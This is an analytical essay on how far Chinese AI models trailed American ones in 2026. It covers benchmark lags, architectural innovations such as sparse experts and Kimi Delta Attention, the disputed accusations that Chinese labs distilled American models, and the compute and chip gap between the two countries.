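*国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes two quiet months after K3's release, when Chinese developers released mainly small, fast models while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took turns in the lead. Some Chinese readers began to ask whether their country's models were finished. By October the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis index.

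The gap fell to 3 points when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October. The new model scored 55 and ranked fourth. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of it at 58, and Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 at 53 each. These four American models were all less than two months old.

The improvement was very uneven. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, compared Artificial Analysis's results for K3 and K3.1 Pro, which is the same model with further post-training:

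| Test | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work on a computer's command line) | 13% | 67% |
| Cyber Index | 41% | 64% |
| AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 58% | 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 47% | 52% |
| CritPt (physics research) | 23% | 25% |
| Intelligence Index | 44 | 55 |

K3.1 Pro got much better at using tools to complete tasks but only slightly better at physics or expert questions. It was also weak in scientific computing by Moonshot's own figures, scoring 38.1 on one benchmark against 63.3 for Opus 5.5 and 68.1 for GPT-6 Astra. The gains are real, and command-line work is a large part of what customers pay for, but three months of extra training on one kind of task can apparently move a model far up a general ranking.

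Moonshot had not changed Kimi K3, so the model's drop from 57 points in July to 44 in this table comes from changes to the index.

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out attacks because of growing fears about AI-powered hacking. The company did this by removing cyberattack material from the training data. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) says the removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. That is still more than double the 33% that its predecessor, K3, scored on the same test.

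This makes the cyber lag harder to estimate. A low score used to mean that the developer hadn't managed to do better, but since October it could also mean that the developer chose not to. The July finding about K3 is also out of date as a guide to what Moonshot can build.

By early December K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 18 points on 祁's figures. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap to the top closed models at 11 to 12 points, presumably because it used an earlier version of the index or different rivals. The gap was 3 points in July, 12 in mid-October, 3 again in late October and at least 11 in December, so the figures could support a report of parity or of a comfortable American lead, depending on the week.

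Raschka avoids the changing scale by using another measure from Artificial Analysis, the Progress Index, which is meant for comparisons over time. In December, Fable 5.2 scored 368 on it and K3.1 Pro scored 337. When their weights came out, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 days and K3.1 Pro 64 days. By this measure, the lag at release has halved in less than two years.

The same data allow a rough check on scaling01's forecast of when a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview. Fable 5, released on 9 June, is about as capable as Mythos Preview on ECI. K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index by 4 November, within five months of Fable 5's release and four months earlier than scaling01 forecast. The indices are different, and the Progress Index may overstate K3.1 Pro's capabilities as the Intelligence Index overstated K3's, but the forecast now looks too pessimistic about China.

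### Putting the estimates together

Here are the main estimates, with the lag in months:

| Estimate by | Model | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | ECI | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January–May 2026 | ECI | 4 on average (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Own suite | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Own suite | 6 |
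| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | Progress Index | 2.1 at release |

In the second half of 2026, Chinese models probably trail American ones by two to four months on coding and office work. The lag is probably about six months on difficult reasoning, hacking and any test whose questions are kept secret. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimated a similar lag for GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai.

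It's harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. Raschka's figures suggest that it is, and so do UK AISI's, since it had put the lag in hacking at six to ten months for earlier open models. But Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between open and closed models grew from three months to four. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, but by Raschka's measure it was twice as large then as it is now.

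Extrapolations disagree too much to show when, or whether, Chinese models will catch up. Mozilla estimated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on ECI.

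All this supports a weak version of premise 3. Chinese developers can stay within months of the frontier, which no other country outside the United States has done as consistently. According to *My bets on open models mid 2026*, 4o4-ai's summary of Nathan Lambert's predictions, Lambert is surprised that closed models haven't pulled further ahead, given how much more compute their developers have. But the premise has to explain who leads, and China doesn't. Every model at the frontier of ECI from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Following is also easier than leading, because the leader has already shown what is possible and roughly where to look. A short lag is therefore consistent with either a large Chinese research capacity or a much smaller one that is very good at catching up.

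### Unreleased models, reliability and cost

Public rankings compare models that the public can use, which may not include a laboratory's best. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, although it may not have been the final version. The company announced it on 7 April for a limited programme and released Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, on 9 June. So people at Anthropic may have had this level of capability 105 days before the public did, which is longer than Kimi K3's lag on Raschka's measure.

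Chinese developers have unreleased models too, but they seem to hold them back for less time. scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing could delay American releases by about a month. If that's right, tests of released models make the lag between laboratories look shorter than it is. The public lag matters to a company or hacker choosing a model, but the lag between laboratories matters more to a government worried about which country will first have some dangerous capability.

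Rankings are also a poor measure of reliability. In the simulated attack on a company network, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts, and it completed all 32 steps once. The two most reliable American models finished in six and seven of their ten attempts. A small difference at each step is enough to produce this gap. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a model would need about 93% per step to finish one attempt in ten, and about 98.7% to finish six or seven. Two such models could easily score nearly the same on a benchmark of short questions.

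Lambert likewise believes that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open models with similar scores. His original post, *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), mentions that closed developers might have the advantage of reinforcement learning directly on user feedback. A developer whose model runs on other people's servers sees much less of that feedback.

Chinese models look best on cost, though list prices exaggerate their advantage. K3.1 Pro costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, half as much as Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model produced 150 million tokens on the Intelligence Index, while the median for comparable models was 87 million. At the same price per token, a model that produced the median number would have cost about 40% less in output.

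CAISI tried to get around this by comparing the actual cost of running models on tasks they both solve. It compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

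## Original engineering and distillation in Chinese models

There are two competing explanations of how Chinese developers stay within months of the American frontier. The first is their own research and engineering, and premise 3 depends on this explanation. The second is distillation, in which they trained their models on the outputs of better American ones. If distillation is the main cause, China's lead in papers has little to do with its models, and progress should slow once American companies shut off access.

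The same model can benefit from both distillation and original engineering. Distillation supplies training data, usually for post-training, while the inventions that Chinese developers have published are mainly ways to train and run a model with less computation.

### Sparse experts and compressed attention

A language model is a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes one token at a time and holds most of the parameters. A mixture of experts splits the feed-forward part into many small networks, the experts. A router scores every expert for the token at hand, and only the highest-scoring ones run:

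output = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … (chosen experts only)

Here x is the token's representation, E₁ and E₂ are experts, and g₁ and g₂ are weights based on the scores. DeepSeek's version has many narrow experts, plus shared ones that run on every token so that the others don't all have to learn the same basics. Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the rest idle. Older designs added a training penalty to prevent this, but the penalty interferes with learning. DeepSeek mostly avoids the penalty by raising the scores of idle experts and lowering those of busy ones.

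DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion on each token, according to the company's paper *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Training it on 33 trillion tokens took about 10²⁵ operations, by the rule of thumb for estimating training compute. Using every parameter on every token would have taken 33 times as many. The real saving in compute is smaller, because a model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters would also be better than V4 Pro.

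V4's other main saving is in attention, which dominates the cost of long texts. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. The model also has to store some numbers for every earlier token, the key-value cache. Some of V4's layers reduce both costs as follows:

1. They merge the stored entries of every *m* neighbouring tokens into one, using a weighted average with learned weights.
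2. A small, cheap network rates how relevant each merged entry is to the current token.
3. The full attention calculation runs only on the *k* entries with the highest ratings.
4. The most recent tokens also stay available unmerged, because nearby words usually matter most.

If *m* were 4 and *k* were 1,000, a text of a million tokens would shrink to 250,000 entries, and each new token would need a full comparison with only 1,000 of them. V4 alternates these layers with others that merge much larger groups of tokens and attend to all of the resulting entries, which gives a coarse view of the whole text.

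DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4 Pro needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2. The savings on short texts are much smaller. DeepSeek also wrote software that lets chips exchange data and calculate at the same time, and in its tests the software ran models 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives. It tested the software on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and published the Nvidia version.

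It is hard to say how much of this American companies have adopted. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss is a mixture of experts, but Google researchers were building such models years before DeepSeek existed. The leading American companies keep their designs secret, so they could be using compressed attention or something better.

### Reinforcement learning in R1

American adoption is easier to see for the method behind R1, which DeepSeek calls group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In reinforcement learning, the algorithm needs to know whether an attempt was better than expected. The older standard method, which OpenAI published in 2017, trains a second network to predict the score, and that network can be as large as the model itself. GRPO drops it. The model attempts the same problem several times, and the average score of the group serves as the expectation:

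advantage of an attempt = (its score − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of eight attempts are right and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, but limits how much the model can change in one step. If the model always or never solves a problem, every attempt has an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

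GRPO saves the memory and computation that the second network would use. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek also reported using the method without worked examples. It trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, from a pretrained model by rewarding only correct answers in the required format. R1-Zero's score on a school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Ai2 used a variant of GRPO for its Olmo 3 models, and Nvidia has used the method for its Nemotron models. Both American developers built on Chinese research, though neither is among the three companies at the frontier.

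### Attention and optimisation in Kimi K3

Moonshot took a different approach to long texts. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that three of every four attention layers in K3 use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). These layers keep a memory of fixed size and update it with each token, so they have no cache that grows with the text. In simplified form, the update is:

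new memory = faded old memory + β × (new value − value the memory already returns) × key

The key works like an address in the memory, and β sets how strongly the new value replaces the old one. The model writes only the difference between the two values, so repeated information takes up little room. The fading rate varies across the memory, so some details can last much longer than others.

Every fourth layer keeps ordinary attention because a memory of fixed size eventually loses information. In Kimi Linear, an experimental model from 2025, KDA cut memory use by up to 75% and made text generation up to six times as fast at a million tokens. The memory saving is about what one would expect if three layers in four no longer need a cache.

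K3 also changes how information passes between layers. Most models add each layer's output to a running total with equal weight, so each layer's contribution gets diluted in a deep model. K3 instead learns which blocks of earlier layers to draw on. In Moonshot's experiments, this method needed 20% less training computation to match the performance of the usual design.

The third change is to the optimiser, the rule that turns measured errors into parameter updates. Moonshot uses a version of Muon, an optimiser developed in 2024 by Keller Jordan, a researcher in the United States, and collaborators. An ordinary update to a table of parameters tends to be large in a few directions and tiny in the rest. Muon rescales the update so that it is about equally large in all directions. Moonshot reported in 2025 that Muon reached the same result as the usual optimiser with about half the computation.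 Moonshot also added a safeguard to keep very large runs stable. DeepSeek then adopted Muon for V4 and cited both Jordan's work and Moonshot's.

Moonshot says these changes, together with a sparser mixture of experts and better data, made K3's training about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor's. The company didn't disclose K3's training data or methods at launch, so outsiders couldn't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data.

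KDA also has mixed origins, since it refines an earlier design by researchers at MIT and Nvidia. *Complex KDA* (2026), from a group with German, Swiss and EU funding, analyses and extends the method. It is unknown whether the leading American companies use KDA. Architecture research does not divide well into Chinese and American, because each side has been improving the other's published work.

### What distillation transfers

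Helen Toner leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she notes that Google researchers developed distillation in 2015 and that Google still uses it to make its small Gemini Flash models. The disputed practice is distilling a competitor's model in violation of that competitor's terms of service.

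Distillation takes little compute to transfer behaviour, such as how to break a problem into steps, when to use a tool, or what a good answer looks like. In DeepSeek's test, it worked much better for a small model than reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on examples from a set of about 800,000 that R1 had helped to generate, and the model scored 72.6% on the mathematics contest. A Qwen model of the same size, trained with large-scale reinforcement learning and without R1's help, scored only 47.0%.

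The student model still needs a capable base. US agencies say that Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, but DeepSeek pretrained V4 Pro on 33 trillion. Even 10 billion tokens would be 0.03% of that. Distilled text can therefore make up a large part of the post-training data but only a tiny share of the pretraining data. It also doesn't include the teacher's weights, the design of its layers or the software that keeps thousands of chips busy. Toner likewise says that distillation can speed up or replace some phases of development but can't be used to steal a whole model.

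A developer can also distill its own models more effectively than a rival can. To make V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match them all. At each step, the single model wrote its own text and learned from the probabilities that the specialist models assigned to every possible next token. A customer of Claude or ChatGPT normally sees only the text, and so lacks most of that information.

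### The accusations of 2026

American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation many times in 2026. These are the main accusations that came with a number, from the accusers' own statements and from Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026):

| Date | Accuser | Accused | Scale alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
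| 23 February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| 23 February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | About 25,000 fraudulent accounts |
| 8 September | NSA, FBI and CISA (US security agencies) | Those four, StepFun and Z.ai | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges |
| 30 September | OpenAI | Moonshot, for a "core cluster" of the activity | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users in two days |

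OpenAI had also complained about DeepSeek in a February memo to Congress, and Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable 5.

Toner considers Anthropic's February 2026 report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, the most detailed of those from the companies. Anthropic said that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It also said that MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot verify the matches, but the claims are specific enough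 that they would embarrass the company if they were false.

The evidence for OpenAI's September accusation is weaker. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI gave no technical grounds for blaming Moonshot and declined to share more "for security reasons". OpenAI also wasn't sure that all of the activity was related. The activity peaked in late July, after Moonshot had released K3 on July 16, so most of it could only have helped a later model.

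The three agencies went furthest, calling distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy and saying the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They alleged that Moonshot used outputs of Claude Fable 5 in the post-training of K3 and that DeepSeek used distilled data for R1, which in their view made DeepSeek's claim of very low computing costs false. That last conclusion doesn't quite follow, because DeepSeek's own computing bill could still have been small even if it did use American outputs. But a small bill wouldn't mean that anyone could build such a model from scratch for the same money.

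China has rejected the charge and insisted that its AI sector made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Moonshot, according to 佘, attributed K3's improvement to original architecture, including KDA and the new optimiser. When *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper in 2025, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model would have picked up AI-written text from the web.

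Moonshot's answer is a bit evasive. A company can design its own architecture and still train it on someone else's outputs, so the existence of KDA doesn't show what was in the training data. In July, independent researchers made a better objection by pointing to the lack of public evidence about K3 (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

American industry is also divided. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter that defended distillation as an essential technique and asked for narrow legal remedies against unlawful extraction. Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face were among the signatories. The companies behind the letter sell chips, run cloud services or release open models, so they have an interest in the outcome. Anthropic, which used its report to argue for export controls on chips, has an interest too. A Chinese specialist in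 intellectual property told Caixin Global that neither country's law defines distillation clearly, which would explain why the accusers lobbied instead of suing.

It seems very likely that several Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale. Three American companies reported it separately, and Toner, who warns against overrating distillation, calls the evidence strong. How much it helped is a separate question, and the number of exchanges is only a rough guide. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million is more than four times the size of the set that worked so well for DeepSeek's small models, while DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 is less than a fifth of it. (One exchange may be a single step in a longer task, so the units don't match exactly.)

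### Does Chinese progress depend on distillation?

Anthropic believes that Chinese advances "depend in significant part" on what developers extracted from American models. Two observations from 2026 seem to support this.

The first is K3's uneven skills, strong in coding and office work but weak in hacking. The Decoder points out that Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain few good examples of hacking. A model trained on that dataset would be weaker at hacking than at tasks Claude helps with freely.

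The filter theory fits the hacking results, but K3 was also behind in research-level mathematics, which Claude doesn't refuse to discuss. A simpler explanation is that Moonshot put its effort into the skills customers pay for. Later results also count against the filter theory. On one cybersecurity test that Franzen reports, K3.1 Pro scored 95%, up from K3's 58%, although Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training data. In September, Anthropic warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). If filters had kept these skills out of reach, Chinese developers shouldn't have gained them so quickly. The tests differ from the one K3 failed in July, so these results aren't conclusive.

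Second, the two quiet months following K3 came after American companies had tightened their defences. 佘 writes that many people in China took this timing as a sign that the accusations were true.

But two months is a short time in model development. Any large model due in August or September would have been well into pretraining before the defences changed, so a sudden loss of access could have spoiled its post-training, but the model would still have existed. Chinese developers may also have chosen to concentrate for a while on fast, cheap models, which took real research. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), from September, describes a new architecture in which most of a user's prompt skips much of the model. Of its more than 700 billion parameters, the model uses 8 billion on each token it reads and 16 billion on each token it writes.

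The main evidence for original engineering is K3.1 Pro, which came out in October, about three months after OpenAI said it had shut down the campaign against its models. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the gains came from using far more computation in post-training, for reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. The results seem to fit this method, since the model improved most on command-line work, which a program can check automatically, and only slightly on expert knowledge and physics.

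For 佘, this is the clearest counterexample to the claim that Chinese models come entirely from distillation. It's a good one, but Moonshot could have used data it collected before the defences tightened, and the defences may not have blocked everything. Reinforcement learning can also draw on distillation indirectly, since a model could improve through its own trial and error on tasks that an American model wrote and graded. Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek had used Claude to grade answers, and that the labs wanted either high-quality answers or tens of thousands of tasks to train on.

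The published architectures are stronger evidence because they can't be distilled from another model's answers, which don't reveal how that model's layers handle attention or which optimiser trained it. Compressed attention and KDA must have come from research, and other people can run the code. However, these architectures mainly explain why Chinese models are cheap to train and run. A saving of 20% or even 60% in training helps a company with few chips to compete, but it doesn't show where the models' skill at using software tools came from.

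On balance, distillation probably saved Chinese developers months of post-training work, especially in coding and tool use, and their own engineering accounts for most of the rest of their progress. Toner similarly thinks distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the primary reason Chinese companies can follow so fast, and she considers several other factors at least as important. The agencies go further than the public evidence supports when they call distillation "core".

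The next year should test this better. If distillation was essential and American defences against it hold, Chinese models should fall further behind, especially in skills that a program can't check. So far they haven't, at least by Raschka's measure of the lag at release.

### Following and overtaking

Even a developer that copied nothing would spend less by following than by leading. Suppose one in ten promising ideas works at full scale and each test costs $20 million. The leader has to spend about $200 million on average for each success, while a follower who knows which idea worked can spend $20 million.

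Knowing that an approach works helps a follower decide where to use its computing chips and when to keep going after early failures, even if the leader doesn't publish its methods. When OpenAI presented o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's reasoning and most of its methods, but it disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning and that results improved when the model thought for longer. DeepSeek released R1 four months later.

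A follower usually spends more than a tenth of the original cost, because it still has to work out the details. In 1981, the economist Edwin Mansfield and colleagues studied 48 new products and found that, on average, imitating them cost about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long. The products were chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery, so the figures are only loosely relevant to AI.

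Following well doesn't lead automatically to overtaking. If a follower reproduces every advance *d* months after the leader, then:

follower's ability today = leader's ability *d* months ago

If the lag *d* is constant, the follower stays behind forever, however fast both improve. A better follower has a smaller *d*, but imitation alone can't put it ahead. DeepSeek estimated that V4 Pro's reasoning trailed the frontier by three to six months.

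佘 describes a common view that distillation is a shortcut for followers but can't take them to first place. This is mostly right, but a model can surpass the one it was distilled from. A developer can generate many answers, keep only those that pass a check, and then use reinforcement learning to improve on them. Chinese models have already come first on particular tests. At its release, Moonshot's K3 led every other model on a test of automating work in business software. Moonshot could not have achieved this by imitation alone, unless it was copying different strengths from several rivals.

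To overtake American companies across the board, a Chinese developer would have to find advances that none of them had already shown to work. GRPO, compressed attention and KDA suggest that Chinese teams can have original ideas of this kind, and those ideas have been good enough for others to build on. But Chinese developers would no longer save money by following proven ideas. They would have to pay for the many ideas that fail as well as the few that work, and most of that cost is compute.

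## How access to computing power limits what research can deliver

The main objection to premise 3 is that good research can't produce a frontier model without enough compute. The United States has far more chips than China, so on this view American companies will stay ahead no matter how good Chinese research becomes.

### How much compute each country has

Researchers usually count AI compute in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Stanford HAI put the world total at 17.1 million H100e in its 2026 index. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. This gives the United States about seven times as much as China, or very roughly 12 million H100e against 1.7 million.

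Smuggling makes China's total computing power uncertain. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. Epoch AI separately estimated how many chips were diverted from legitimate supply chains and how many were resold by dealers in China. Every smuggled chip has to go through both steps, so the two estimates should agree, and they overlap substantially. Trade records also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

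Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. ServerNews, a Russian trade site, relayed a South China Morning Post report that China would have remote access to about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These chips are outside China, so they shouldn't count towards its 10%. Including them might reduce the American advantage from sevenfold to between fourfold and sixfold.

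A large training run needs its chips in one place, or at least closely connected, so the size of the biggest data centres matters as well as the national total. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a site in Inner Mongolia that is probably one of China's largest. They used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and inferred which chips were inside from estimates of Huawei's sales. They estimated that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, worth 81,000 H100e (with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

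Horinger is still big enough to train the Chinese models of 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro took about 10²⁵ operations, which 81,000 H100s, each running at 400 trillion operations a second, could do in under four days. Huawei's chips would probably take longer, and the site likely has many other users. But a shortage of chips doesn't prevent Chinese developers from training models of this size. The shortage limits them more when they want to train something much larger, or to run hundreds of experiments first while also serving customers.

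### Huawei's chips

Chinese chips have taken over much of their home market. Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026 while Huawei's reached 28%, according to IDC figures in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Li (2026) reported in the Taiwanese trade paper Digitimes (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*) that domestic chips had passed half of the market but Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models. Market share is a poor guide to chip quality because export controls keep Nvidia's best products out of China.

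Somala and Bye estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's flagship chip for the year, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the computing power of Nvidia's B300 and half that of Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022. With a quarter as many chips and a seventh of the power per chip, Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

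The quality figure is rough. Cottier and Bye rate the older Ascend 910C at 0.76 of an H100, which would make it better than its successor, the Ascend 950. Huawei designed the 950 for less precise arithmetic, which AI developers increasingly use, so a comparison at higher precision may underrate it. Even if the 950 were twice as good as Somala and Bye think, Huawei would still be more than ten times behind in total.

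There are two main reasons why Huawei can't easily close this gap:

- **Manufacturing.** SMIC, the company that makes Huawei's chips, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC does for Nvidia. Denser chips require advanced lithography machines, which print circuits with light. The United States and its allies restrict their sale to China, and Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese versions until after 2030. Huawei can compensate by making its chips bigger, but a bigger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Recorded Future reported in May 2025 that only about 40% of Huawei's Ascend chips came out usable, up from 20% a year earlier.
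- **Memory.** An AI chip is only as fast as the memory that feeds it, and China depends on foreign companies for the best kind, high-bandwidth memory. Without it, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% in 2028.

Huawei plans to make up for weak chips with better systems. It wants to link 8,192 chips so that they work almost like one machine, while Nvidia links 72 chips with much faster connections. Huawei also aims to stack layers of processors from 2030, but Nvidia will reportedly do this in 2028. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

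Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't make enough for China. DeepSeek reportedly plans to install 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*. At half an H100 each, they would provide 80,000 H100e, about as much compute as Horinger has now.

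### Spending

The most quoted figures on AI investment come from Stanford HAI's index. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China (The Next Web, 2026), a ratio of 23 to 1.

The ratio leaves out state money, which exaggerates the difference. Chinese "guidance funds", which mix public and private capital, put about $16 billion a year into companies that are probably related to AI, according to Recorded Future. Adding this to the Chinese total would reduce the ratio to about 10, although the private figure may already include some of the money and the definition of an AI company is broad.

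However, private investment figures also leave out much of what companies spend from their own profits. This omission matters in China, where Alibaba and ByteDance are large buyers of chips, but it probably matters more in the United States. Recorded Future cites a projection of over $320 billion in American AI capital spending for 2025, more than the whole private investment figure. The true ratio could therefore be above or below 23.

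Future spending depends partly on revenue, and Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. The Chinese government can make up some of the difference. According to Hart, the industry ministry is aiming for 9,800 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. An exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about what 1,000 H100s can do at their peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. If the target uses the same arithmetic, it is the equivalent of nearly 10 million H100s, which is less than the United States appears to have already.

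### From a compute gap to a time lag

How far behind should a country be if it has seven times less compute? The answer depends on effective compute:

effective compute = hardware compute × algorithmic efficiency

If a new training method needs half as many operations for the same result, a developer who adopts it has twice the effective compute on the same chips. Effective compute is hardware compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so if hardware compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold.

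Suppose the leader's effective compute is E today and grows *g*-fold a year. A rival has *k* times less, or E / *k*. To find how many years the rival is behind, one looks for the time L when the leader had that amount:

1. L years ago, the leader had E / *g*ᴸ.
2. Setting this equal to the rival's E / *k* gives *g*ᴸ = *k*.
3. Taking logarithms gives L = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*).

If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year (*g* = 13.5), a tenfold disadvantage in compute (*k* = 10) puts a follower behind the leader by *L* = ln *k* / ln *g* = 2.303 / 2.603 = 0.885 years, or about 10.6 months. That is how long ago the leader had a tenth of its current effective compute.

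Current growth rates are a little lower. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4-fold a year in 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. For algorithms, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, which means efficiency grew about 2.8-fold a year. That estimate is old and covers pretraining only, so it is the shakiest input. It gives a *g* of 11.2 if hardware compute grows at OpenAI's rate and 8.4 if it grows at the world's:

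| Comparison | *k* | Lag if *g* = 11.2 | Lag if *g* = 8.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI compute in each country | 7 | 9.7 months | 11.0 months |
| Round number from the example above | 10 | 11.4 months | 13.0 months |
| Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 | 13.1 months | 14.9 months |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026 | 25 | 16.0 months | 18.1 months |
| Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2028, without foreign memory | 100 | 22.9 months | 26.0 months |

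The last two rows show what might happen if Chinese developers had to rely on Huawei alone, which they don't at present. Even then, they would be about one to two years behind, according to the formula. Each halving of China's compute adds only three to four months to the lag, however much compute China started with.

The formula assumes that *k* stays constant, that both countries use equally efficient algorithms, that they devote the same share of their compute to developing models, and that capability depends only on effective compute. All four assumptions are questionable. For example, if American hardware grew 4-fold a year and Chinese hardware 3-fold, the lag would lengthen by about 1.4 months each year.

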